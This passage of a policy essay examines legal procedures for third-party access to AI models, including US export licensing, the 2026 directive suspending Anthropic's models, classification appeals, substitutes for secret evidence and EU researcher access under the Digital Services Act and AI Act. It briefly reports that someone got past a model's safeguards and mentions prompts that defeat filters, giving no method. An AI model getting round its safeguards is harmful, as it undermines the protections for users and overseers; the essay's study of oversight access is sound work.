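If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must write to the applicant within five days of deciding. The letter gives the legal basis, the specific reasons as far as national security allows, and what changes, if any, would make BIS reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to reply, and unless BIS changes its mind, the refusal becomes final on the 45th day after the letter. The applicant then has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS.

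The requirement to name changes that would make a request acceptable would be valuable in AI disputes. A developer that refuses an evaluator "for security reasons" doesn't tell the evaluator what it would accept. Many disputes might be resolved if the developer had to say, for example, that it would agree to the same work on an isolated machine, or with two named people instead of six.

Courts can do little for an unsuccessful applicant. Clinton's order creates no right to judicial review, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts licensing from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people normally sue an agency for acting unreasonably. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their legal powers, but that is hard to prove. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a federal appeals court refused to suspend a Chinese clothing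 company's listing on a trade blacklist because the company had not shown that officials clearly exceeded their authority.

A dispute outside export law shows what the exemption takes away, which is a judge's ability to demand the government's record and at least see when it contains little. In early 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department (also called the Department of War), designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued, and the government had to submit the record that justified its actions. The judge called that record "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

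### Deadlines and delays

An application can take longer than the 90-day limit because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions, while officials check a recipient through government channels, and while the United States consults other countries or seeks assurances from them. The rules treat the Defense Department as consenting if it does not respond, but they do not provide for approval if BIS is late, so the applicant has to keep waiting.

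For years, this mattered little in most cases. BIS took 38 days on average to process about 38,000 applications in the 2023 fiscal year and denied 2% of them, according to Reuters. But in August 2025, Reuters reported that turmoil at the agency had stalled thousands of applications. The interagency deadlines had not changed, so they could not make up for an agency that had stopped issuing decisions.

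The End-User Review Committee, a related body that decides which foreign companies belong on trade blacklists, handles delay differently. If its members have not reached a majority by the deadline, the case moves up to the next level, according to the copy of its rules published by CustomsMobile. This is safer than treating silence as consent when a mistake would be hard to undo. An arbiter could reasonably treat a developer's silence as consent to remove a redaction, but if the developer ignores a request for model weights, the arbiter should send the question to someone more senior at the company instead of releasing the weights.

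### When showing something counts as exporting it

If a developer releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A conversation can count as a release, and so can letting someone inspect the material if they learn the technology from it. US citizens, permanent residents and people with refugee status do not count as foreign persons.

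A British researcher might visit a developer's San Francisco office to read the code that trains its models. If exporting that code to the United Kingdom requires a licence, the developer needs one before showing the researcher the code. A locked room with no phones would stop the researcher from copying the code, but seeing it would still count as a deemed export.

A foreign evaluator usually cannot get an export licence alone, because only someone in the United States can apply for a licence to export from the country. In practice, that means the developer. A developer that doesn't want to admit the evaluator can choose not to apply, which leaves the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) with no application to decide. An access agreement should therefore require the developer to apply promptly for any licence the work needs and to show the evaluator any refusal.

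A BIS licence to release technology to an organisation normally also covers the organisation's permanent foreign employees at the licensed site, though BIS can exclude particular nationalities. An evaluation group that relies on visiting academics or short-term contractors might need separate permission for them.

Developers may also cite export law when no licence is needed. An arbiter could require a developer that raises this objection to name the control it believes applies or to ask BIS, which aims to answer questions about an item's classification within 14 days and requests for a general opinion within 30. The parties should settle the question before the visit begins to avoid losing time on site.

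### From model weights to model use

The first US export control aimed specifically at model weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration published in January 2025. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule created a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The requirement covered copies of the weights but not answers from a model running on an American server, so a foreign evaluator could still have tested such a model remotely.

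BIS never enforced the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the agency told its enforcement staff to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

Thirteen months later, the government went much further. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

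Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for something that previously did not require one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government does not publish these letters and has sent many of them to chip companies that sell to China. The letters take effect without the committees and deadlines that apply to an ordinary licence application. The company can apply for a licence afterwards, but it has to stop the activity in the meantime.

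Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of this. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order, and argued that other public models could do the same things. It had a commercial interest in that conclusion. Customers and outside experts could not check either side's account, because the government published neither the letter nor the evidence.

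The legal basis was also doubtful. According to Mayer Brown, BIS took the position in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software on someone else's server is not an export if the user receives no code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners.

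Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. On June 26, Lutnick let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, he withdrew the order, including its application to deemed exports, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them. Legion then dropped its case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court decided whether letting a foreigner use a model is an export.

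The order lasted 18 days, much less than the 90 that an ordinary licence can take. The government must be able to act in an emergency before a dispute is resolved, but Anthropic had to negotiate with the department that had issued the order, without a neutral reviewer to test the evidence. Anthropic was at least large enough to get the department to hear its case. An outside evaluator with one foreign employee would have had to wait for Anthropic and the department to reach a settlement.

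### The November 2026 rule

On November 19, 2026, BIS put a new rule into effect to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they cannot buy. The words "remote access" in its title, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, make it easy to mistake for a rule on access to AI models.

The rule restricts exports of chips to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This measure is based on a chip's speed and the size of the numbers it handles. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. The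 rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

A researcher who sends queries to a model, or reads its activations on the developer's server, is not renting a data centre on that scale, so the rule does not affect ordinary evaluation. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) finds that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on remote computing but does not entirely overturn it.

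The new rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export category for model weights, and as of December 2026 no category covers weights specifically. Sending weights abroad still carries legal risk because other rules restrict dealings with sanctioned countries and military users. But developers can no longer cite the 2025 control to refuse access, and the old opinions on hosted software still support remote testing by foreigners. However, Lutnick withdrew the June order without giving up the power he had claimed, so a similar letter could stop an assessment halfway through.

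BIS wrote the November rule with other government bodies. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. An access dispute involving national security may therefore depend on officials who take no part in the ordinary licensing procedure.

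A separate chip rule from January 2026 requires an independent laboratory in the United States to confirm, before each approved shipment, that certain advanced chips match the licence application, according to PolicyRisk. The laboratory cannot have a financial stake in any company involved in the sale. A similar check on AI access would help an arbiter because it could confirm that the developer had provided the agreed model and that the evaluator's computers were secure. The laboratory would not have to decide whether the research was worthwhile.

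### A panel that overrules classifiers

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, allows officials to classify a document only if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security and they can identify or describe the damage. It also forbids them to classify information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. AI developers face similar temptations when they decide what to redact, but their evaluation contracts rarely prohibit redactions made for these reasons.

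Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular classified document for release. If the agency refuses, or takes more than a year to decide, the requester can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members are senior officials from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Council staff. The CIA also votes when a case involves its own information. The panel decides by majority vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the President.

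The panel has often overruled agencies, releasing at least some additional material from roughly two-thirds of the documents it ruled on in its first twenty years. In Freedom of Information Act lawsuits over classified records, judges very rarely overrule agencies and normally defer to an official's sworn statement that release would be harmful.

The panel's votes are strong evidence that agencies claim more secrecy than they need, because its members work for the government, handle secrets every day, and had no obvious reason to be careless. But the votes do not show that two-thirds of all secrets are unjustified. Requesters choose which refusals to appeal, many of the documents are decades old, and a partial release may add only a few sentences.

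The panel probably overrules agencies more often than judges do because its members have the clearances and experience to question a claim of harm. A State Department official who has read thousands of diplomatic cables can tell when a warning about foreign relations is exaggerated. Also, not all members answer to the agency whose document they are reviewing. A court-appointed neutral can be just as independent but may have to learn the subject from the side that wants to keep the secret.

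An AI panel could not copy this membership exactly, because a security engineer from Google, for example, would understand OpenAI's claims well but would also learn its secrets. Former employees, academics with suitable clearances and staff of government testing institutes would be safer choices, provided the developer could object to a specific conflict of interest.

Requesters have also waited years for a decision, which is far too long for an AI assessment. They have to argue without seeing the disputed passages, and the panel's published decisions show what it released but give little explanation for what it kept secret.

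People with authorised access to a document can also challenge its classification. The order requires agencies to protect them from retaliation and lets them take the dispute to the panel. This would suit embedded evaluators, who may read a file in full and then disagree with the developer about what they can publish. Unlike outsiders, they can argue about the actual words, and the neutral only has to decide on the redaction.

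### Substitutes for secret evidence

Sometimes information really is too dangerous to disclose but too important for the other side to do without. Congress dealt with this problem in the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, which applies to federal criminal cases. Defendants had been threatening to reveal secrets at trial unless prosecutors dropped the charges, a tactic known as "graymail". The act works as follows:

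1. Before trial, prosecutors can ask the judge to let them delete secret passages from the evidence they give the defence, provide a summary, or admit the facts that the evidence would tend to prove. The judge can consider this request without showing it to the defence.
2. If the defence wants to use classified information at trial, it must give notice and describe the information.
3. The judge holds a hearing, in private if necessary, to decide which of that information is relevant and admissible.
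4. Prosecutors can offer a summary or an admission instead. The judge accepts it if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense".
5. If the substitute is not good enough and the attorney general still refuses to disclose the information, the judge normally dismisses the charges. If a milder penalty would be fair, the judge can drop only some of them, exclude a witness's testimony or decide the affected issue against the government.

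Judges have been willing to take the final step of dismissing a case. In the late 1980s, prosecutors charged Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica, with lying about his part in the Iran–Contra affair, a secret scheme to arm rebels in Nicaragua. The trial judge found that the proposed substitutes for the classified information would not let Fernandez defend himself properly. The attorney general refused to release the information, so the judge dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 1990.

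Substitutes can replace witnesses as well as documents. Zacarias Moussaoui, charged over the September 11 attacks, wanted testimony from captured members of al-Qaeda, but the government would not produce them. In 2004, an appeals court borrowed the act's test and held that written statements based on the witnesses' interrogations could be an adequate replacement. The judge and both sides would help prepare the statements, so the government could not choose only the passages that helped its case.

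METR's report on the Hugging Face incident used similar substitutes when the investigators paraphrased reasoning that OpenAI would not let them quote, but nobody independent compared the paraphrases with the originals. An arbiter could compare a few dozen passages in an afternoon and state whether a reader of the substitute would reach the same conclusion as a reader of the original. For a dangerous weakness in a model's filters, the developer could admit how often the filters failed and for what kind of request, without revealing the prompts that defeated them.

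The act's test would need some rewording for research, because an evaluator has no defence to make. The arbiter would instead ask whether the substitute gives the evaluator substantially the same ability to test the claim in the agreement. This would rule out a general assurance that the filters work well, and probably a summary that the developer wrote without letting the neutral read the original records.

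If the government appeals a disclosure order during a trial, the act requires the appeals court to hear the argument within four days of the trial's suspension and decide within another four. A defendant can't appeal until after a conviction. This imbalance makes some sense, because a higher court can order a new trial but cannot make a published secret confidential again. In an AI assessment, however, an evaluator who wrongly loses access may never get another chance to examine the same model, so both sides need a quick appeal.

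### Researchers have no seat at the table

Export licensing settles disagreements between agencies that all want to protect national security but differ about how. The Commerce Department usually argues for exporters, but nobody votes on behalf of the people who would benefit from an independent safety test. Officials could therefore count every risk of letting a foreign evaluator inspect a model but leave out the danger of an undiscovered fault, as the risk ratings by Hurel and colleagues do. An access arbiter would need at least one member whose job was to argue for the value of the research.

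The government also keeps some of its criteria secret. In June 2026, Trump created a voluntary arrangement that lets agencies preview powerful models before release. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the threshold for choosing these models is classified, and asks what recourse people have if a decision based on such a threshold goes against them. A developer may be able to ask officials about its own model, but an evaluator outside the government cannot prepare an argument about a threshold it is not allowed to know.

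No private arbiter could overrule an export order, however weak the evidence for it. If an order blocked part of an assessment, the arbiter could decide only what the developer still owed the evaluator. That might mean giving the work to cleared American staff, using an approved summary, or extending the contract until the government lifted the order. The ruling should also stop the developer from citing the order to withhold files it does not cover. The June directive, for example, applied to Mythos and Fable but not to Anthropic's other models.

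## The European procedure for researchers and the AI Office's powers

Researchers have a stronger position under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines. Article 40(4) lets them apply for a company's internal data, and a public authority decides whether the company must provide it. The right covers only services that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

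The European Commission (2025) set out the procedure in a delegated regulation, a set of detailed rules under an existing law. The regulation settles many points that OpenAI's contracts with its evaluators do not settle, such as how quickly someone must rule on an objection and who pays for mediation. Researchers have been able to apply since late October 2025, but none had won approval by mid-September 2026.

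### Seven conditions

Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, an independent authority that supervises online services. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to order access. That is usually Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which had this role for 15 of the 25 services then designated, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

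The regulator's guide for applicants, Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, summarises what a vetted researcher must show:

1. The researcher belongs to a research organisation.
2. The researcher is independent of commercial interests.
3. The application discloses who funds the research.
4. The researcher can keep the data secure and confidential and protect personal information.
5. The data and the period of access are necessary for the research and proportionate to its purpose.
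6. The research concerns systemic risks in the EU or the measures a platform takes against them.
7. The researcher will publish the results free of charge.

According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, children and health. A general interest in how a product works is therefore not enough to justify access.

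Researchers can apply directly to the coordinator that decides the request or through the coordinator in their own country, which adds an initial assessment and forwards the file. The deciding coordinator must consider that assessment but makes the final decision, under the provisions reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

The regulation also helps researchers request data they have never seen. Each platform must publish a catalogue of data that researchers might request and suggest suitable ways of viewing it. Researchers can also request data that the catalogue omits. The recitals (explanatory notes) in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) give examples of data that researchers can request, including users' engagement histories, results of tests on new features, and the change history of content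 moderation systems.

In practice, the catalogues are underdeveloped and very superficial, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026). Researchers still have to guess what data a company keeps, and then persuade an official that they need it.

### The coordinator's order

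The deciding coordinator has 80 working days to refuse an application or send the platform a legal order called a "reasoned request". The order sets the start and end dates for access and the conditions for viewing the data. The coordinator publishes a summary of the order so later applicants can see what it has approved.

The coordinator chooses those conditions after considering suggestions from the researcher and the platform. It can let the researcher receive the data directly or require them to work in a secure environment run by the platform or someone else. The operator of a secure environment must document that it gives each researcher an individual login, keeps a record of access, and provides enough computing power for the project.

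Platforms must also supply codebooks and other documents that explain the data. They cannot restrict standard analytical tools in ways that hinder the research unless the order allows it. Similar rules would have helped the newspapers suing OpenAI when they worked in the San Francisco inspection room.

The regulation gives the platform no right to edit the researcher's results. But the coordinator can take account of a proposed non-disclosure agreement, so a platform that wants to restrict publication has to argue for this before the researcher sees the data. This is better for the researcher than a dispute over redactions after most of the work is done.

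### When the platform objects

A platform has 15 days to ask the coordinator to amend the order. Article 40 allows this only if the platform does not have the data or if giving access would create "significant vulnerabilities" in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. User privacy is not a separate ground for objecting, because the coordinator already considered it when vetting the project and choosing the viewing conditions.

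The platform has to propose either another way to view the same data or different data that would be good enough for the research. For example, a company that objects to handing over chat logs might let researchers view them in a secure environment or provide a smaller sample.

The coordinator then has 15 days to decide. When the platform objects on security or secrecy grounds, Article 12 of the delegated regulation requires the coordinator to consider three things:

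- whether the platform has substantiated the vulnerability and its significance
- how likely the resulting harm is and how severe it would be
- how far the viewing conditions in the order reduce the risk

Suppose researchers want a sample of ChatGPT conversations about an election, and OpenAI objects that the logs would reveal how its filters work. OpenAI would have to explain which parts of the logs would reveal this. The coordinator would then consider how likely these researchers are to leak the information, what an attacker could do with it, and whether a secure environment would prevent most of the damage.

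The last factor is the most useful, because companies often argue against disclosure as if the material would be made public. Under the recitals, commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers see the data, but they do not automatically justify a refusal. According to Bruns' summary, Weller noted that platforms had called their data too sensitive for researchers while regularly selling it. A platform that does this would struggle to substantiate its objection.

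The test leaves out the value of the research and the harm that might follow if nobody does it. This omission is partly offset because the coordinator has already found the data necessary and proportionate. However, the regulation gives no guidance on how much remaining risk is too much, so two coordinators could agree on every fact and still reach different decisions.

The coordinator must tell the researcher about the objection and can ask for more information, but the regulation gives the researcher no right to read or answer the objection. If the platform proposes a substitute dataset, the coordinator should still ask the researcher about it, because the researcher is the person most likely to notice if it lacks a crucial field.

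When a platform claims not to have the data, the coordinator considers whether the platform has supported that claim with evidence and whether the problem is permanent. An official with 15 days to decide would struggle to test such a claim as thoroughly as the newspapers tested OpenAI's account of its logs.

Article 14 lets the coordinator consult independent experts before issuing an order or deciding on an objection. The experts must have no ties to either side and no interest in the outcome. The coordinator could, for example, ask a database engineer whether a claimed technical obstacle is real. Consulting experts does not extend the deadline, so the coordinator would need to have suitable experts ready before the objection arrived.

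### Mediation between company and regulator

A platform that disagrees with the decision has five working days to request mediation under Article 13. The coordinator can decline. If it accepts, the two sides have 20 working days to agree on a mediator and begin mediation, which can last up to 40 more. The coordinator must check that the mediator is independent and knows the subject. The platform pays all the costs, and either side can end the mediation early.

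If the mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands. If it succeeds, the coordinator takes the agreement into account and changes the order where appropriate. Any party can go to court before, during or after the mediation.

The researcher cannot start the mediation and can join only if the coordinator invites them. The mediation is therefore closer to a settlement talk between a company and its regulator than to a hearing between a company and a researcher. The coordinator and the platform could agree on data that satisfy them both but no longer answer the researcher's question. A right to attend would be a simple improvement. Because the platform pays the mediator, attending would take some of the researcher's time but little money.

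These are the time limits for an application that goes through every stage:

| Stage | Who acts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vet the application and issue the order | Coordinator | 80 working days |
| Ask for changes | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on the changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Request mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Both | 20 working days |
| Mediate | Both, with the mediator | 40 working days |

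The working days add up to 145, or 29 weeks, and the two 15-day periods add a little over four weeks. The total is about 33 weeks, not counting public holidays, extensions, court cases or the time the platform needs to deliver the data. Nearly half of the 33 weeks passes before the platform receives the order.

Mediation accounts for 13 of those weeks. The regulation does not state whether the platform must hand over the data during mediation, although its wording suggests the next steps wait until mediation ends. That gives a platform a reason to request mediation even if it expects to lose, and the fee will hardly deter a company of this size. The main safeguard is the coordinator's right to decline the request, which a coordinator should use if they suspect the platform of stalling.

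### A year of applications

The coordinators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, and the subjects included illegal content, advertising and AI features. A Commission official said no researcher had obtained access by then, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026).

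In her talk on September 16, Weller said that coordinators still had not approved any applications. The application portal had been open for 46 weeks, nearly three times the normal limit for a decision. A coordinator can take longer in justified cases if it gives the researcher its reasons and a new date, and the regulation sets no limit on the extension.

No application had been approved, so platforms had no order to contest. The two-way exchange over trade secrets, the Article 12 test and the mediation procedure, which are the scheme's most interesting ideas for an access arbiter, therefore remained untested in September. No court appears to have ruled on a dispute over vetted access.

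Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) give the best account of a refusal in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for TikTok data that included posts the company's research tool did not reliably provide, reshares outside the platform, content users had reported, and internal moderation guidelines.

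The applicants filed their request through the Dutch coordinator on October 28, 2025, and Ireland's regulator refused it on February 19, 2026, after about 80 working days. The regulator found that they had not met five of the seven conditions. In its view, they had not proved that they were researchers, shown enough independence from commercial interests, demonstrated adequate security, justified the data and period they wanted, or explained what they would publish and how they would protect personal information.

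One problem was that the researchers had sent proof of their university employment in a language other than English or Irish, the only two in which the Irish regulator assesses documents. Full-time academics at Dutch universities are clearly researchers, so an official could have asked for a translation in the first week. The other failings were probably more serious, but a list of them in November would have been much more useful to the researchers than a refusal in February.

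Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves more than the regulator. They had prepared the application like a research grant proposal, but it was a legal filing that a company could challenge in court. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They think a heavy burden of proof is appropriate for such sensitive data, even though two members of their team misjudged what the procedure required after taking part in an official trial of it.

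That burden may favour large universities over small research groups. Applicants have to meet recognised information security standards and file a separate application for each platform, even to study the same question. Weller also described coordinators going through several rounds of questions with researchers before considering approval. These exchanges should prevent careless refusals like the one over language, but they also make the 80-day limit a poor guide to how long an application takes.

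Irish law governs the result even for a researcher who applies through another country. Goanta and Iamnitchi discovered that the Dutch coordinator's assessment was a non-binding opinion, so they had no decision to challenge in the Netherlands. The Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), an updated text of the Irish statute, gives a refused applicant 14 days to request a review in writing and state their grounds, which is little time for a university that has to find an Irish lawyer.

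Platforms also face uncertainty about how to challenge a researcher's eligibility. The amendment procedure lets them object that they don't have the data or that sharing it would create vulnerabilities, but not that the researcher should never have qualified. A platform making that last objection may have to use the Irish act's appeal procedure, which also has tight deadlines, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a note by the Irish law firm Matheson.

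### Who punishes a refusal

A platform has a legal duty to comply with a coordinator's order. The Commission, rather than the coordinator, is ultimately responsible for enforcement and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission has already used this power to protect access to public data, such as posts that anyone can view. Article 40(12) gives researchers a separate right to this data. They apply directly to the platform, which makes the first decision. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing such research.

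The decision against X settled several recurring arguments. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, a platform can break the law by charging researchers for access, particularly if it offers them no alternative. It also cannot reject people solely because they lack an institutional affiliation, and researchers can be based anywhere as long as their research concerns risks in the EU.

These rules are clear, and any platform can apply them to the next request. But the Commission fined X 17 months after publishing its preliminary findings against the company in July 2024. The Commission also does not give opinions on individual complaints about public data and looks instead for signs of a wider breach. A researcher whose project depends on one dataset needs a faster remedy, so the coordinator's power to order access matters even if the Commission has to enforce the order.

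### The intermediary that Europe left out

An earlier European proposal would have put a specialist body between platforms and researchers. In May 2022, a working group of the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-backed network that studies disinformation, recommended an independent intermediary to review researchers and their projects. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation took up the idea the following month, and platforms that signed the relevant part promised to help develop and fund such a body.

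The DSA allows something similar, since the Commission can create "independent advisory mechanisms" where necessary. The Commission has used this power only for the expert consultations in Article 14 of the delegated regulation. Coordinators can hire an expert for one case, but no permanent European body reviews all the applications.

The Commission had a sound legal reason for its choice, since a coordinator, unlike a voluntary body, can order a company to provide data. A body that relied on platforms for funding might hesitate to annoy them. Still, the first year of applications makes the proposal look better than it may have in 2022. A specialist reviewer would have learned what data each platform holds and could have corrected weak applications before they joined the queue in Dublin. The panels that review requests for clinical trial data already do much of this work.

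The intermediary could have checked the researchers' qualifications and security once, for use in every later application, while the coordinator kept the power to order access. Instead, each coordinator has to build up its own expertise, and most of the work falls on the Irish coordinator.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, the first such designation for an AI chatbot. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls it a "hybrid service" because it can both answer prompts and search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include giving vetted researchers access. Ireland's regulator will be the coordinator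 that decides on access.

OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. But most people use ChatGPT mainly to chat, and it is unclear how far the designation covers conversations that involve no search.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. They explored ways to bring ChatGPT under the DSA three years earlier, so they are not neutral about the law's reach, but their argument is reasonable because the same model writes answers with and without search, and a user may not notice when it has searched. However, they also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network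 and not for its messaging service, which gives OpenAI a precedent for a narrow reading.

The answer will determine which logs researchers can request. A study of how ChatGPT selects news sources fits the designation well. A study of what it tells teenagers about self-harm would address a recognised systemic risk, but many of those conversations would involve no web search. OpenAI could argue that such conversations fall outside the scheme, and the objection procedure does not clearly provide for that argument.

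Some AI search features are already covered because they are part of a designated service. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, filed one of the first applications for internal data about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. It wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the summary. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe AlgorithmWatch as already using vetted access, but 12 days later Weller said that coordinators had not approved anyone, which suggests that AlgorithmWatch was still waiting.

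The list of designated services last changed in August, when ChatGPT was added, according to an October update of Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. Anthropic's Claude and Google's separate Gemini app are not on the list, so researchers have no Article 40 right to data from them, however dangerous the underlying models may be.

Even for ChatGPT, the scheme suits some requests better than others. Conversation records, user complaints and product test results resemble the examples in the recitals. Model weights are unlike those examples, and a researcher would struggle to show that a copy was necessary and proportionate. A right to "data" would also have to be read broadly to support an order to run tests on an unfiltered model. The scheme would probably not cover the internal model involved in the Hugging Face incident, because that model was not part of a service that OpenAI offered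 to Europeans.

The procedure is also slow. If someone applied at the start of January 2027 and the case went through every stage, the dispute could last until late August, which makes the procedure almost useless for checking a model before its release.

### What the AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act regulates models directly, whether or not they are part of a search engine. It applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks, and places extra duties on those whose models pose systemic risks. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these providers. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break these rules.

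Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that the act requires and any further information it needs to check compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, what it wants, and the deadline. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which may help identify the right documents to request.

Article 92 also lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from EU countries. It can do so if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks in one of the most capable models. The Commission can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

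Article 92 does not mention weights, but its phrase "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to cover access to a model's internal signals on the developer's servers. It would be a weaker basis for demanding a copy of the weights, and the developer could reasonably reply that a less risky method would answer the same question.

The Commission can appoint experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. They must have relevant technical expertise and be independent of any AI provider. The independence requirement could be difficult for the few organisations with the most experience to meet, since several of them have agreements with OpenAI.

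A company that intentionally or negligently refuses access to its model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. It is less clear how far a company could challenge the demand for access before the Commission fined it. An early ruling would be better for both sides, because a company should not have to risk 3% of its turnover to find out whether a demand was lawful.

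Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the act to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may ask only for strictly necessary data, must protect the data against cyberattack, and must delete them when no longer needed. A company therefore cannot refuse a demand for material simply because it is secret.

By early December 2026, the Commission appeared not to have announced any demand for access to a model under these powers. This is weak evidence that it has not acted, because it does not have to announce demands and may prefer to settle matters through dialogue. ENISA's wait for Anthropic's Mythos 5 began before the powers took effect, but a similar dispute now would be a good test of whether the Commission is willing to use them.

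OpenAI will soon be subject to both the DSA and the AI Act. The DSA also gives the Commission powers to investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems. Burges Salmon warns that the duties under the two laws do not align neatly and may conflict. The laws could still be useful together. For example, if logs obtained under the DSA showed signs of a dangerous pattern, the AI Office could use the AI Act to examine the model that produced it.

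### No right for researchers under the AI Act

When the Commission demands access to a model, it acts as a claimant rather than an arbiter, and it can punish a refusal. It chooses the question and decides whether the answer is good enough, and a judge becomes involved only if the company goes to court. This is sensible for a regulator, but it gives a university group no way to ask for a ruling on its own request.

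The act lets two outside groups prompt the Commission to investigate. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a possible systemic risk and can ask the Commission to obtain information the panel needs. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain that its provider has broken the rules. Researchers who belong to neither group can still write to the AI Office, but it does not have to open an evaluation or share what it learns.

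In its dispute with OpenAI, Apollo could tell the AI Office that its access was too narrow to support a safety claim. The office might take the complaint seriously because OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which commits it to "appropriate" outside access. The office could demand the missing records for itself or question whether OpenAI was keeping its commitment. But the act gives Apollo no procedure for obtaining an order that would let its own staff see those records.

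A researcher whom the Commission appoints as an expert could get much more direct access to the model than most vetted researchers get under the DSA. But the expert would be working on the Commission's question, under its confidentiality rules. Unlike vetted researchers, who must publish their results, the expert has no duty to publish, so outside scientists might never get to check a serious fault the expert finds.

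## Designs for a neutral access arbiter

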